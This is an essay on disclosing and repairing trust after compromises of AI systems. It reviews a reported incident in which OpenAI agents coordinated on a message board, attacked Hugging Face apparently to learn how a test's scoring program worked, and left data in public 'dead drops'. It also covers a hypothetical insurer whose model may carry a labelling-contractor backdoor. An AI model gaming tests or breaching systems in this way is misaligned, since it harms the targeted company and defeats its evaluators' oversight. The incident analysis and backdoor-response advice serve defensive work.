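This shows how little a customer could conclude from the first statement about what the intruder had taken, though none of it contradicts Hugging Face's claims about its packages. OpenAI was also late, and admitted that an internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet in late May and that early signals could have prompted a faster response.

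Exame reports that outside consultants, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate OpenAI's report. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, carried out a separate investigation of the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. OpenAI didn't pay for the assessment, but it gave the team roughly $400,000 worth of free model use. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The team states that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they noted.

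Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. The two groups disagreed even though both had thousands of records, which is a good reason not to put a motive in a first notice.

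In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the investigators say they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also say that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and called for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have. That seems a reasonable standard for serious incidents, but no company has offered it voluntarily.

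More importantly for Hugging Face's customers, the team was not asked to check OpenAI's claims, and it studied the agents rather than Hugging Face's systems. SC Media's sponsored article *Dead drops in public* provides a little outside evidence. A security firm recovered 510 of the agents' files from two public repositories, including material taken from Hugging Face. The files cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted over four days. They confirm that data left the company, but they can't rule out tampering.

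Hugging Face had brought in outside forensic specialists by 16 July, but noze still listed independent confirmation as missing after the technical report came out. No public report from those specialists seems to have followed, so the findings about source code and digests rely on Hugging Face's own account. The company was candid about its failures, including security alerts that nobody connected in time, which makes deliberate concealment less likely but is weaker evidence that the reviewers missed nothing.

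### Why a suspected model is harder to clear

The insurer can deal with its price list in an afternoon. An engineer restores the legal team's copy, and staff use the answer logs to find the customers who received the wrong figure.

A tip that the labelling contractor took money from a garage would be much harder to handle. All 14 model files would match their approved copies, because any poison would be in those copies too, and restoring last month's version could restore the same backdoor. The insurer also couldn't narrow its search to a few answers, because the suspect model has written every answer since its release.

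Testing would help less than it did before the tip. The insurer's June tests caught 12 of 20 planted backdoors. If the tip raises the chance of a backdoor to 30%, a clean result from those tests lowers it only to about 15%, a risk few brokers would accept.

Replacing the model is usually better than trying to show that it is clean. The insurer can discard every label the contractor supplied, have its own staff relabel the chats and fine-tune the original base model again. This may take a few weeks, during which employees answer customers' questions. If the base model is also suspect, the insurer needs a different one. It should keep the suspect model in isolated storage, because a later test may find what today's tests can't. It should also review past claims in which the garage did unusually well. Afterwards it can truthfully say that it replaced the model as a precaution, but not that the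 old one was clean.

### What each group needs to hear first

When a compromise is suspected, users need advice on how to respond sooner than they need an explanation of what happened. For example, Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity while it was still investigating whether the intruder had reached their data.

| Group | In the first message | Once the insurer has established it |
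|---|---|---|
| Customers | The assistant is off; which answers to double-check; how to reach a person | Whether their own answers or personal details were involved; how to claim for a loss |
| Partners | Time of the failed check; the part affected; whether to disconnect or replace keys | Names and hashes of altered files; a list of answers sent to their clients; evidence for each finding |
| Employees | Who is in charge; what to tell callers; an instruction not to delete or restart anything | The cause; which reports from staff helped; changes to their work |

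Employees should hear about a suspected compromise a few minutes before customers do, because customers will start calling them. Partners may need to hear at the same time as employees if their software is still passing on the assistant's answers.

The insurer can wait to announce the cause, the culprit and the motive. It can also wait to say that nobody took personal data, since it can't support that claim until it has worked out what the intruder was able to read. It should hold back any estimate of the number of people affected until it can say how it counted them. It may keep private how the intruder got in until it has closed that route, but it shouldn't delay a warning for that reason.

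### Research on repairing trust

Most experiments on repairing trust involve individual people. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed participants a recorded interview with an accountant accused of wrongdoing in an earlier job. An apology repaired more trust when the accusation concerned competence, and a denial repaired more when it concerned honesty. The results also depended on the evidence that emerged later, with denial working better if it pointed to innocence and apology if it pointed to guilt. When the insurer first suspects a compromise, it doesn't know which evidence will emerge, so it has no basis for a denial.

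Lying does more lasting damage to trust than selfish behaviour alone. In *Promises and Lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had people play a repeated game in which they decided whether to trust a partner with money. Trust recovered after selfish behaviour if the partner then behaved well for long enough, but it never fully recovered if the partner had also deceived them, even after an apology and a promise. An insurer that finds a mistake in its first notice therefore has a strong reason to correct it openly before someone else does.

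The timing of an apology matters too, at least with robots. *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) tested 319 people in a simulated office evacuation with a robot guide that had already made a mistake. Apologies and promises repaired trust when the robot made them as it next asked people to follow it, but not when it made them immediately after the mistake. The insurer still has to send its warning at once, to stop people relying on wrong answers. But it should repeat the explanation on the day it switches the assistant back on, when customers are deciding whether to use it.

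Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. In Esterwood and Robert's *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), a robot co-worker kept making mistakes and then apologised, denied them, explained them or promised to improve. None of these four responses fully restored people's view of the robot, and denial was the least effective.

The largest study, *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2022), tested apology messages on 1.5 million Uber customers who had had late rides and measured their later spending. A late ride reduced that spending by about 5% to 10%. The most effective apology came with a coupon, while repeated apologies could do worse than no apology. This supports the insurer's promise to pay for wrong answers, although a late ride is much less serious than a tampered insurance quote.

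All these findings apply only loosely to a compromised AI system. Uber's customers knew that their ride was late and could see whether the next one was on time, but the insurer's customers can't see whether an intruder is still in the document store. Outside confirmation might therefore matter more to them, but the closest test of that here is the later evidence in the accountant experiment, which is very different from an audit of a company's servers. An apology could also restore trust in an assistant that is still compromised, leaving customers worse off than if they had stayed away.

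### The insurer's first notice and its correction

The insurer posts its first notice at 2.40 a.m.:

"During a routine check at 2 a.m. today, 9 February, we found that a home-insurance price list used by our online assistant did not match the approved copy. We have switched the assistant off. We don't yet know the cause or how many customers are affected. If the assistant has given you a price or an excess since 2 a.m. on 8 February, please check it with us before relying on it. Our phone lines open at 7 a.m. We will stand by anything we confirm in writing. We will post an update here by 2 p.m., even if we have nothing new to report."

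The owner of the public claim about policy documents withdraws it at the same time. Over the next three days, the investigators find that someone used a stolen staff password. The same person had altered a supplier's repair guide on 3 February, so the first notice needs correcting:

"Correction, 12 February. On 9 February we asked you to check prices and excesses that the assistant had given since 8 February. That warning was too narrow. Someone using a stolen staff password altered a repair guide on 3 February and a price list on 8 February. The assistant used one or both documents in its answers to 86 customers, and we have written to all of them. We are sorry, and we will pay for any loss those answers caused."

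"The intruder could also have used the password to read our notes on returning customers. We have found no sign in our logs that anyone did so, but we are still checking them. The password did not allow changes to the model files, which matched the approved copies on 10 February. We have hired an outside security firm to check these findings and will publish its conclusions by 12 March. Our original notice remains below."

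The first notice was wrong because the insurer took its dates from the last clean comparison, which didn't cover suppliers' guides. The insurer would have done better to ask customers in that notice to check any recent answer that mattered to them, until the investigators had examined everything the assistant reads. Brokers receive the correction, the names and hashes of both altered files, and a list of the affected answers sent through their software, so they can warn their clients without waiting for the outside firm.
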